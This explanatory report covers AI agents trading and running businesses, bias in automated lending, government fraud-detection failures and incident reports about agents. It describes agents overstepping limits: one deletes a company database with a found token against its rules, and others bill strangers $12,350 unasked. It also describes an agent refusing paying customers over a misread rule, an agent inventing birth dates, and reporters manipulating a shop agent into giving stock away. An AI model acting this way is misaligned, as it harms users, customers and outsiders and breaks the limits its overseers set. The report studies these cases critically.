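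Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the set-up. They persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Apparently, a shop that makes money from well-meaning customers can still lose all its stock to people who set out to exploit it.

### Trading contests and luck

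In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days. All six received the same prompts. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the contest, Alpha Arena, was meant to find out whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. No person intervened, as Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

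| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000. GPT-5 came last. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts its loss at 63%, though other sources give slightly different figures.

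The contest is weak evidence of which model trades best. Suppose a trader with no skill has an account that rises or falls by about 5% a day at random. Gains and losses partly cancel out, so the typical swing over 17 days is 5% × √17, or about 21%. Among six such traders working independently, the best would match or beat Qwen's result, with a gain of at least 22%, about six times in ten.

The standings also changed a great deal during the contest. DeepSeek's gain reached about 50% and then fell to about 10%, according to the software company iWeaver. ForkLog quotes Nof1's founder as saying that Qwen took the lead only "at the very end". If the contest had ended a few days earlier, a different model might have won.

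Chance swings of this size explain the losses less well, since four of the six models lost at least 42%, twice the typical swing. Perhaps the accounts moved by much more than 5% a day, which would make Qwen's win even less informative. Trading fees could also have steadily reduced the balances. Because all six models traded in the same market over the same days, a single fall in prices could have hurt several at once.

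Showing skill would take a much longer trial. If a good trader gains 0.2% a day on average, with random daily swings of 5%, its total gain takes (2 × 5 ÷ 0.2)² = 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to reach twice the typical random swing over the same period. *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that the organisers warned that short-term returns may reflect randomness, and that they planned longer tests with several prompts per model.

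In another contest, run for HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, ten models traded currencies at live prices for six weeks. According to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen came first again, with a gain of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek came last, with a loss of 15.1%. Even if luck alone decided the winner, Qwen would have had a one in ten chance of winning again.

### Trials in 2026

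Newer agents have run whole businesses, mostly at a loss. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent built on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Within a month, the agent had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, which made the agent forget earlier orders. By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

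A San Francisco shop run by a Claude agent went from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Its losses are poor evidence of what happens without supervision, because a visiting reporter found that people still approved the agent's decisions. A shop can also lose money because few people visit it. The surplus gloves are better evidence of unintended transactions than the café's overall loss.

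Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes agents that harmed outsiders. Seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 of their combined capital, and cost about $2,800 to run.

One agent, built on Qwen 3.8, sold reviews of software code. When email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, it switched to a payment service that emails invoices itself. It then billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. An agent built on Grok 4.5 did the same, for $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents and cancelled the invoices after recipients complained. Unlike the participants in Project Deal, the recipients could see the harm at once, so it was detected quickly.

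Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports the most recent trial, in which current models each ran five online businesses, 15 in total. Each business started with $1,000 on 30 November 2026 and operated for 77 hours. The revenue figures come from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
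| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs attributed the model's first place to a calculation that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. A principal who wanted a working business would hardly consider this a success. The gap between first and second place could also easily be chance, since each model had only five businesses and one of Claude's, which sold funeral programmes, accounts for half of its losses.

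Some errors from 2025 recurred. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, much as the first shop agent had invented a payment account. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly, which was the opposite mistake to that of the shop agent that granted every request.

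In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, by contrast, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra ends the year with about $15,500 on average, according to *Vending-Bench 2*. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the real businesses had only three days to find customers. The real trial's rules also banned unsolicited messages to strangers, so it couldn't show whether current models would send invoices like those in the Bottleneck Labs trial if nothing stopped them.

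## Records of automated decision systems already in use

Trials with real money have so far involved few agents and lasted days or months. Older automated systems have made millions of decisions about loans, benefits and prices, and many of those decisions are on record. Most of these systems use fixed rules or statistical models rather than language models, so they are a poor guide to the mistakes an AI agent would make. They are more useful as evidence of what happens when software makes decisions at scale with little human review.

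### Separating bias from differences in risk

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that American lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of white applicants in 2018 and 2019. The adverse impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate of 82% divided by the white approval rate of 92%, was 0.89. This ratio alone can't show whether lenders were biased, because Black applicants' credit scores were more than 40 points lower on average.

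Comparing only applicants with the same recorded finances helps, but the records may leave out things the lender knew, such as an applicant's cash reserves.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided much of this problem by studying loans on which the lender bears almost no risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee most ordinary American mortgages. They charge the lender a fee from a fixed table, based only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Suppose two borrowers fall in the same cell of that table, and one pays 4.50% while the other pays 4.58%. The lender pays the same fee for both and is covered if either defaults, so the extra 0.08 percentage points can't be a charge for risk.

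Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as wide at online lenders as at others. Online lenders had narrower gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that mostly serves borrowers with small down payments or low credit scores.

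In a working paper with the same title as the published study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on home purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. At online lenders they paid 5.3 and 2.0 more, which the paper summarised as 40% less discrimination. The published study found no such advantage on the same type of loan, so the 40% figure is best disregarded.

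The draft suggests that a pricing formula that ignores race can still charge minority borrowers more because lenders raise prices where they face little competition, or for customers who seem unlikely to shop around. A loan officer can do this by intuition, and an algorithm can do it by searching past data. If such customers are more often Black or Hispanic, those groups are charged more with no difference in risk to justify it.

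Bhutta and colleagues found much smaller price gaps in loans from 2018 and 2019. With detailed controls for risk, Black borrowers paid 1 basis point more than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid 2 more. Upfront fees added $40 for Black borrowers and $80 for Hispanic borrowers on a $200,000 loan. The size of the price gap therefore remains in dispute, but every estimate is far below the 35 basis points that GPT-4 Turbo added when a prompt described the applicant as Black. Each extra basis point would still cost minority households about $165 million a year, based on the roughly $1.65 trillion they owed on their homes when the 2019 draft appeared.

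### Mortgage decisions by people and by software

Most American mortgage applications pass through automated underwriting before a person decides. The software, usually supplied by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, estimates the risk of default and recommends approval or refusal. It is not allowed to use race or proxies for race, such as neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then verifies the documents and can overrule the recommendation either way.

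This arrangement let Bhutta and colleagues compare the software's recommendations with the lenders' decisions in nearly nine million applications. They narrowed the comparison in steps:

| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points |
| Applicants with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 points |
| Applicants who also match on credit score, debts, loan size, income, lender and other recorded factors | 2 points |

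The gap at the top of the table would have remained even if lenders had followed the software in every case, with no decisions by underwriters. Black applicants' refusal rate would still have been about 9 percentage points higher, because they had lower credit scores and higher debts on average, and the software counted both against them.

The last 2 points could reflect prejudice among underwriters or risks missing from the data. To find out which, Bhutta and colleagues examined the software's recommendations. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the software recommended refusing Black applicants 1.5 points more often. They reasoned that since the software had no access to race, it must have been responding to something else, such as smaller cash reserves. They also found that lenders who were strict with white applicants had wider racial gaps, while the most lenient lenders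 had almost none, which fits a rule about cash reserves better than prejudice. They concluded that disparate treatment accounts for less than 2 points of the gap, compared with about 8 in a well-known study of Boston mortgages from 1990.

The software's 1.5-point gap may not be purely a difference in risk, because even if the software is blind to race, it may rely on inputs that predict race better than they predict default. Bhutta and colleagues set disparate impact aside, though they note that lenders' stricter standards may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the credit risk. A low credit score may also result from earlier discrimination, for instance by employers.

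If prejudice in face-to-face meetings caused the remaining gap, online lenders should have a smaller one. A 2022 version of the study found more unexplained refusals at online lenders than at traditional ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The 2024 version found no clear evidence that online lenders had either more or fewer.

Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market*, asked more directly whether automation narrows the gaps. They used the same federal records, added data on individual loan officers, and compared minority and white applicants who had similar finances and dealt with the same officer at the same bank. Their abstract says that automated underwriting goes with smaller gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. The full estimates appear in Hurtado (2024), in *Essays on Banking and Inequality*:

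| Applicants compared with white applicants | Extra refusals, no software | Extra refusals, with software | Extra cost, no software | Extra cost, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 5.4 points | 0.2 points | −9.0 basis points | +1.2 basis points |
| Black | 5.2 points | −0.1 points | −6.3 basis points | +1.4 basis points |
| Asian | 4.4 points | 1.1 points | −8.6 basis points | −2.8 basis points |

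With software, the gap in refusals nearly disappeared for Hispanic and Black applicants. Minority borrowers paid a little less than similar white borrowers without software, although the figure for Black borrowers could be due to chance. With software, Hispanic and Black borrowers paid very slightly more than similar white borrowers, while Asian borrowers still paid less. On these figures, a Black applicant would gain far more from the better odds of approval than they would lose from the higher rate.

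Switching to a different loan officer made much less difference than using the software. When the applicant and the officer were both Black, the gap in refusals without software was 5.8 points, no smaller than with other officers.

None of this proves that the software caused the improvement. Lenders sent most applications through it, and those they kept out may have been unusual in ways the records don't capture. Among applications that had gone through the software, Bhutta and colleagues still found a 2-point gap for Black applicants, while Hurtado and Sakong found none. The results may differ because one study made a tighter comparison, within a single loan officer's files. Both studies cover software and people working together, not a lender that leaves everything to an agent.

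### A lender whose software decides alone

One American online lender uses software that approves personal loans and sets their interest rates with no human intervention. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses the lender's records for 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, including every monthly repayment and all the information the lender had used to assess risk.

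One study tested for bias by comparing a lender's profits across groups of borrowers. A lender that prices risk accurately charges riskier borrowers more, and the extra interest offsets the extra defaults, so it should earn about the same return on every group. If it earns more on one group, it has charged that group too much for the risk.

Comparing default rates would be simpler but misleading. Suppose a lender approves everybody with a default risk below 10%. If most approved women have a risk of 3% and most approved men a risk of 8%, the men will default more often, even though the lender applied the same limit to both.

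The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Women had therefore paid too much relative to the risk they posed, while Black borrowers and men had paid too little.

Coots and colleagues considered whether the lender had intended these results. The lender aims for higher returns from riskier borrowers, so it might have accepted less profit from safe groups. But it had set some of its highest targets for Black borrowers and men, the groups it earned least from. Differences in how readily borrowers turn down a poor offer didn't explain the pattern either.

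The more likely cause is an error in the risk estimates. The lender wouldn't disclose its risk score, so the researchers built one from the same inputs. Their score underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The lender's actual prices showed signs of similar errors, since women defaulted less than men charged the same interest rate.

When the researchers added race and gender to their model, the errors disappeared. Gillis and Spiess had to simulate this effect of withholding protected characteristics. Adding race and gender would have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points, and raised approvals of women by 1.5 percentage points. American law forbids this correction as disparate treatment.

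The usual checks would probably have missed the fault. Changing only the applicant's gender in a matched-pair test would have produced identical prices. Correcting the error also barely changed the model's overall accuracy. The chance that it would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower rose from 66.5% to 66.7%.

Comparing profits can also miss discrimination because it covers only people who received loans. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the others' loans fairly would appear unbiased. The lender studied also didn't record race or gender. Its records contain estimates based on names and addresses, which may make racial gaps look smaller than they are.

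### The Earnest settlement

Enforcement cases name the lender, which academic studies usually keep anonymous, and describe how it worked. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations, which Earnest denied and no court has tested.

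Earnest's model scored people who wanted to refinance student loans and gave higher scorers better rates. Until September 2017, one input was the average default rate among borrowers who had attended the applicant's college. An applicant with a perfect repayment record could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but did not specify by how much in its allegations.

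Until June 2023, Earnest also applied a rule that automatically refused anyone without at least a green card (permanent residence), before considering their ability to repay. A fixed rule like this treats every applicant consistently and never attracts attention by producing an odd result.

Staff judgement at Earnest didn't correct the lender's model. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule it on both approval and price, although the written policy required a senior officer's consent, and they didn't regularly record their reasons. An underwriter might give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different outcomes. Earnest then designed the model for a newer loan product partly to replicate earlier decisions. If the allegation is right, the newer model applied the inconsistent choices of a few underwriters to every later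 applicant.

Earnest also sent some applicants the wrong reasons for refusal. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes lacked the educational factors the model used, so they picked something else. An applicant refused because of their college might therefore never have learned why. When the model failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work one out without seeing why it had refused the application.

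According to the state, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate. The settlement came nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

People harmed by errors in public benefits can't switch to another provider. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system, MiDAS, to find fraud in unemployment claims and impose penalties. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided some cases, going back as far as 2007, without human backup. In other cases, the system flagged possible fraud and an investigator took over.

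The state later reviewed both kinds. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give an error rate of 93% rather than 85%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure before the review was complete, and the Associated Press (2017) explains that it covered 22,427 cases. The 85% figure comes from the finished review and is the better estimate.

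In most reversed cases, the agency still believed it had paid too much but found no intent to defraud. The computer could detect a mismatch between an employer's wage report and a benefit claim, but it couldn't distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding and treated both as fraud.

The table suggests that investigators halved the error rate, but the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. If the computer referred the more suspicious cases, investigators would have been right more often without being any more careful.

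The 44% is at least as troubling, because a person had worked on every one of those cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had spread an employer's three-month wage total evenly over every week, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been paid while claiming. An investigator who trusted the averaged figure would confirm the accusation. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after staff contacted the claimant and obtained new information.

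Appeals by the accused settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so the agency could not have relied on complaints to learn how large the problem was. Meanwhile, the computer was closing about 60 cases a day on its own, roughly 50 of them with a fraud finding that the agency later withdrew.

The errors also brought in money. MIRS News Service reported that the fund holding the agency's penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and that observers have linked the growth to MiDAS. A private firm that lost money on each error would have had a stronger reason to investigate the errors.

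The computer stopped making fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. The review ended in August 2017, when the agency owed more than $20.8 million in refunds. That sum understates the harm, since many people had fought or feared a penalty they never paid. In the interim report, only 13% of reversals led to a refund. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) confirms that the state made its later reforms binding as part of a legal settlement.

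### Robodebt

The Australian government made the same averaging mistake on a far larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared benefit records with annual income reported to the tax office. Where details of when a person had earned the money were missing, the scheme divided the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, using that average reduces their calculated entitlement to A$50 a fortnight. This produces a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing.

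The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that people who claim unemployment benefit earn a steady income all year. People usually claim because their income has been interrupted. Those with irregular work were the most exposed.

The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In November 2019 it conceded in court that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2020 it settled a class action by agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation, refund the money it had collected, and cancel the remaining debts. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in September 2025, after a royal commission had revealed more about what officials knew.

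Part of the delay came after people inside government had reason for doubt. In 2024, an official investigation found that a former department head had misrepresented legal advice about averaging and delayed advice to the minister. Better software monitoring would have done little to prevent this.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software can overcharge people without making any mistake its owner would recognise. Simulated sellers have learned to keep prices high, but a simulation can't show whether real competitors would do the same. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect among petrol stations in Germany, where their prices are public and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the work in a shorter article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.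 Developers say most buyers let the software run without human intervention.

Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. For each station, they looked for abrupt changes in how often it altered its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to the oil price, and how it reacted to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

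Comparing adopters with other stations would still have been unreliable, since a manager might buy the software because business is already picking up, in which case margins would rise anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it. If headquarters subsidises the software, a station is more likely to get it for reasons unconnected with its local market. The method assumes that the brand didn't change anything else that affects margins at the same time.

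Adoption raised margins by an estimated 15% or so, and the increase came from stations with competitors nearby. This pattern is important evidence because software that only forecast demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals.

The clearest evidence comes from markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing (quoted in Harrington, 2024). Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted it. After adoption, stations were more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little to gain from cutting its price if it knows its rival will match the cut within minutes, as with the shops in the earlier £4 mug example.

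The margin is a small part of what a driver pays. If a station keeps 8 cents a litre, a 15% increase in its margin adds 1.2 cents a litre and a 40% increase adds 3.2 cents. On a 50-litre tank, that is €0.60 or €1.60. Drivers who compared local stations wouldn't have noticed, because prices would have risen at all the stations together.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. An early draft by Assad and co-authors estimated 9% overall, and 28% in markets with two stations where both adopted the software. The researchers couldn't tell whether competing stations had bought the same software, and they found no direct evidence that anyone had agreed to fix prices. The results are consistent with software that learned to avoid price wars, but the researchers couldn't determine what it had learned.

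### What records and experiments can each establish

Records include the outcome of a decision. Coots and colleagues needed to know who had repaid to find that women had paid too much. An experiment in which a language model sets prices for invented applicants can detect unequal treatment, but it can't show whether either price was fair for the risk, because invented applicants never repay or default. Records also show how people respond to a system, such as when investigators accept a computer's figure or accused claimants don't appeal. They can show that a problem went undetected for years, which experiments rarely last long enough to reveal.

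Experiments are better than records at finding causes. Researchers spent years trying to establish whether the last 2 points of the mortgage gap came from prejudice or from differences in cash reserves, a question that a matched-pair test on the software could answer in an afternoon. An experiment can also be run before anyone is harmed, whereas the most detailed mortgage evidence here covers loans made in 2018 and 2019.

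The available records are also a skewed sample. American mortgages and German petrol get so much attention partly because laws require firms to disclose the data. MiDAS, Robodebt and Earnest became known because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often automated systems fail.

If a lender keeps full records of its AI agent's decisions, an investigator could run matched-pair tests on the real files and later compare the prices with actual repayments.

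## Incident reports about AI agents since 2025

Outsiders rarely see firms' records of their agents' decisions, so they usually learn of an error from someone such as the person harmed or a reporter with sources inside a bank. These accounts describe real losses, but early versions often get the amount or the cause wrong.

### A crypto agent that gave away its tokens

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, a cryptocurrency. The agent could trade without approval and had its own account on X. ForkLog reports that its task was to turn the money into $1 million, but Pash describes a vaguer instruction in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which was to be itself and have fun. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's name and gave the agent about 5% of the supply.

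Within three days, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR as a gift, then sent the user every LOBSTAR token in the wallet, about 52.4 million.

The AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent someone more than 50 million LOBSTAR tokens. Estimates of their value range from about $250,000 (Sikder, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, 2026) to about $442,000 (Whale Alert, *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR*, 2026). Both estimates multiply the number of tokens by a recent price. The recipient made only about $40,000 from selling them.

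The gap exists because a quoted price applies only to a small sale. Many small tokens trade against a pool that holds both the token and another currency. Suppose a pool contains 10 million tokens and $50,000, so the price is $0.005 and 52.4 million tokens are worth $262,000 on paper. Under a common rule, the number of tokens times the number of dollars must stay the same after each trade. Selling all 52.4 million tokens therefore leaves about $8,000 in the pool. The seller gets about $42,000, and the price falls by 97%. Nobody can take more than $50,000 out of this pool, however much their tokens are worth on paper.

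Even $40,000 may overstate Pash's loss, since the tokens were mostly a gift and the agent earned a fee whenever anyone traded them. According to Pash, the publicity increased trading so much that the wallet ended the day with over $300,000.

X users noticed the transfer first and alerted Pash, but nobody could reverse it. The usual explanation is a decimal or interface error. In Sikder's version, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Pash blames a crash that forced the agent to start a new session. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed giving tokens away, but it had lost track of the 5% allocation. It checked its balance only after buying the tokens for the gift, and mistook the whole balance for that purchase. His account would explain why the agent sent everything it had, while a thousandfold error would have matched the balance only by coincidence.

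Some people suspected a stunt, and one commenter on Pash's post compared the episode to a playbook for crypto scams. The fees gave Pash a reason to want publicity, but they aren't evidence that anyone staged the transfer.

### A company database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test version of the system. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions that the user hadn't requested. But a file the agent could access contained an access token, a kind of password for software, for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

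An AI agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by using a token it had found to delete a storage volume. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the volume held the company's live database and backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane's newest restorable backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab in Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company later recovered all the data. The incident therefore caused disruption and extra work but no permanent data loss.

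Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He blames Cursor for failing to enforce its rules, and Railway for giving every token full control. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions were available, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them. The route the agent took had no such delay, but Railway has since added it.

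When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from this apparent confession. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate.

In July 2025, written instructions also failed to stop an agent made by the software company Replit from deleting a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

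### A cloud bill for $6,531

In May 2026, a person using the name JertLinc gave an agent full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. The agent's job was to index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly reran its set-up instructions, which created duplicates.

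InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports an AWS bill of $6,531.30 for about a day. AWS later reduced it to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

JertLinc noticed the charge when it reached a payment card. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so a budget alert might not have come any sooner. The agent spent an average of about $270 an hour, so it could run up the whole bill within that delay.

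It is unclear how much of the bill the agent's own mistakes caused. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes DN42 members misleading the agent and deliberately wasting internet traffic that its operator had to pay for. One member wondered whether the first message came from an agent. JertLinc reportedly concluded that the next attempt needed a better agent.

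### Customers' agents in American bank accounts

By October 2026, large American banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts, according to *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). Customers had generally given the agents their login details, although most banks require a person to log in. Some customers may have also let their agents make purchases or move money.

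Unnamed sources told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The article describes no specific payment that a customer didn't want and gives no count of losses.

Banks have noticed AI agents using customers' accounts, but many can't tell whether a customer asked for a particular action. A bank can see the login and the transfer but not the customer's instructions, which are in the conversation with the agent. An unintended transaction can therefore look normal until the customer complains.

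Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills's sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. These statements can both be true, because an agent may follow its user's instructions exactly and still break the bank's rules by logging in. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have restricted agents too, and most banks allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act on it. These banks have many more users than any of the systems in the other cases, but the evidence of financial harm is much weaker.

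### How cases enter incident collections

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures:

| Collection | Main sources | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News articles | About 10 to 30 new incidents and hazards a day |
| AI Incident Database | Published reports grouped by editors | 1,505 incidents in June 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Public reports of incidents and controversies | 2,249 records in June 2026 |
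| Agent Incident Registry | News, security notices, research and legal records | 487 records in September 2026 |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates much of its tracking of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor receives news articles grouped by event. Language models write the summaries and sort about 1,000 events a day into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm; and unrelated events. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD doesn't independently verify them.

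This process can preserve early mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* values Lobstar Wilde's tokens at $441,000 but omits that the recipient sold them for far less.

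The AI Incident Database relies more on human editors. They attach all reports of the same event to a single incident, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The title of a talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), indicates that the database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, about four for every incident it had recorded a month later.

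An incident must be a specific event or a traceable series of events in which AI played a necessary part in actual or near harm. The database's editors record public allegations without deciding whether each one is true. They usually exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard prevented the harm, such as a spending limit that blocked a bad payment.

The collections also use broad definitions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 695 incidents involving agents in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. In 453 of them, a person took part at every step, and many of these involved ordinary chatbots. The other 242 involved systems that did more on their own, including driver-assistance software. One was a clear unintended transaction, in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

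### Why the number of incidents isn't a failure rate

The number of incidents in a collection depends on more than how often agents fail:

Reported failures = agent actions × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose a collection contains 50 reports of wrong payments by agents, and people reported every failure. The failure rate was one in 20,000 if agents made a million payments, but one in 20 million if they made a billion. If the number of payments then quadruples while the failure rate halves, the number of reports doubles even though agents have become more reliable.

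The incident collections don't record how many actions agents take or what share of failures people report. Michigan could calculate an error rate for its fraud system because it knew how many decisions the system had made and reviewed them. The OECD has found that AI incidents are increasing in number but are stable relative to the volume of AI-related events in the news. News volume is a poor substitute for the number of actions agents take.

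Comparing two collections of incident reports doesn't reveal how many cases are missing from both. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one collection and 16 in the other, with six in both. The second collection included 30% of the first one's cases. If it included 30% of all such cases, there would be about 53 (16 ÷ 0.3). But that calculation assumes that being in one collection doesn't affect a case's chance of being in the other. Both collections depend on public reports, so a failure that never becomes public will be missing from both.

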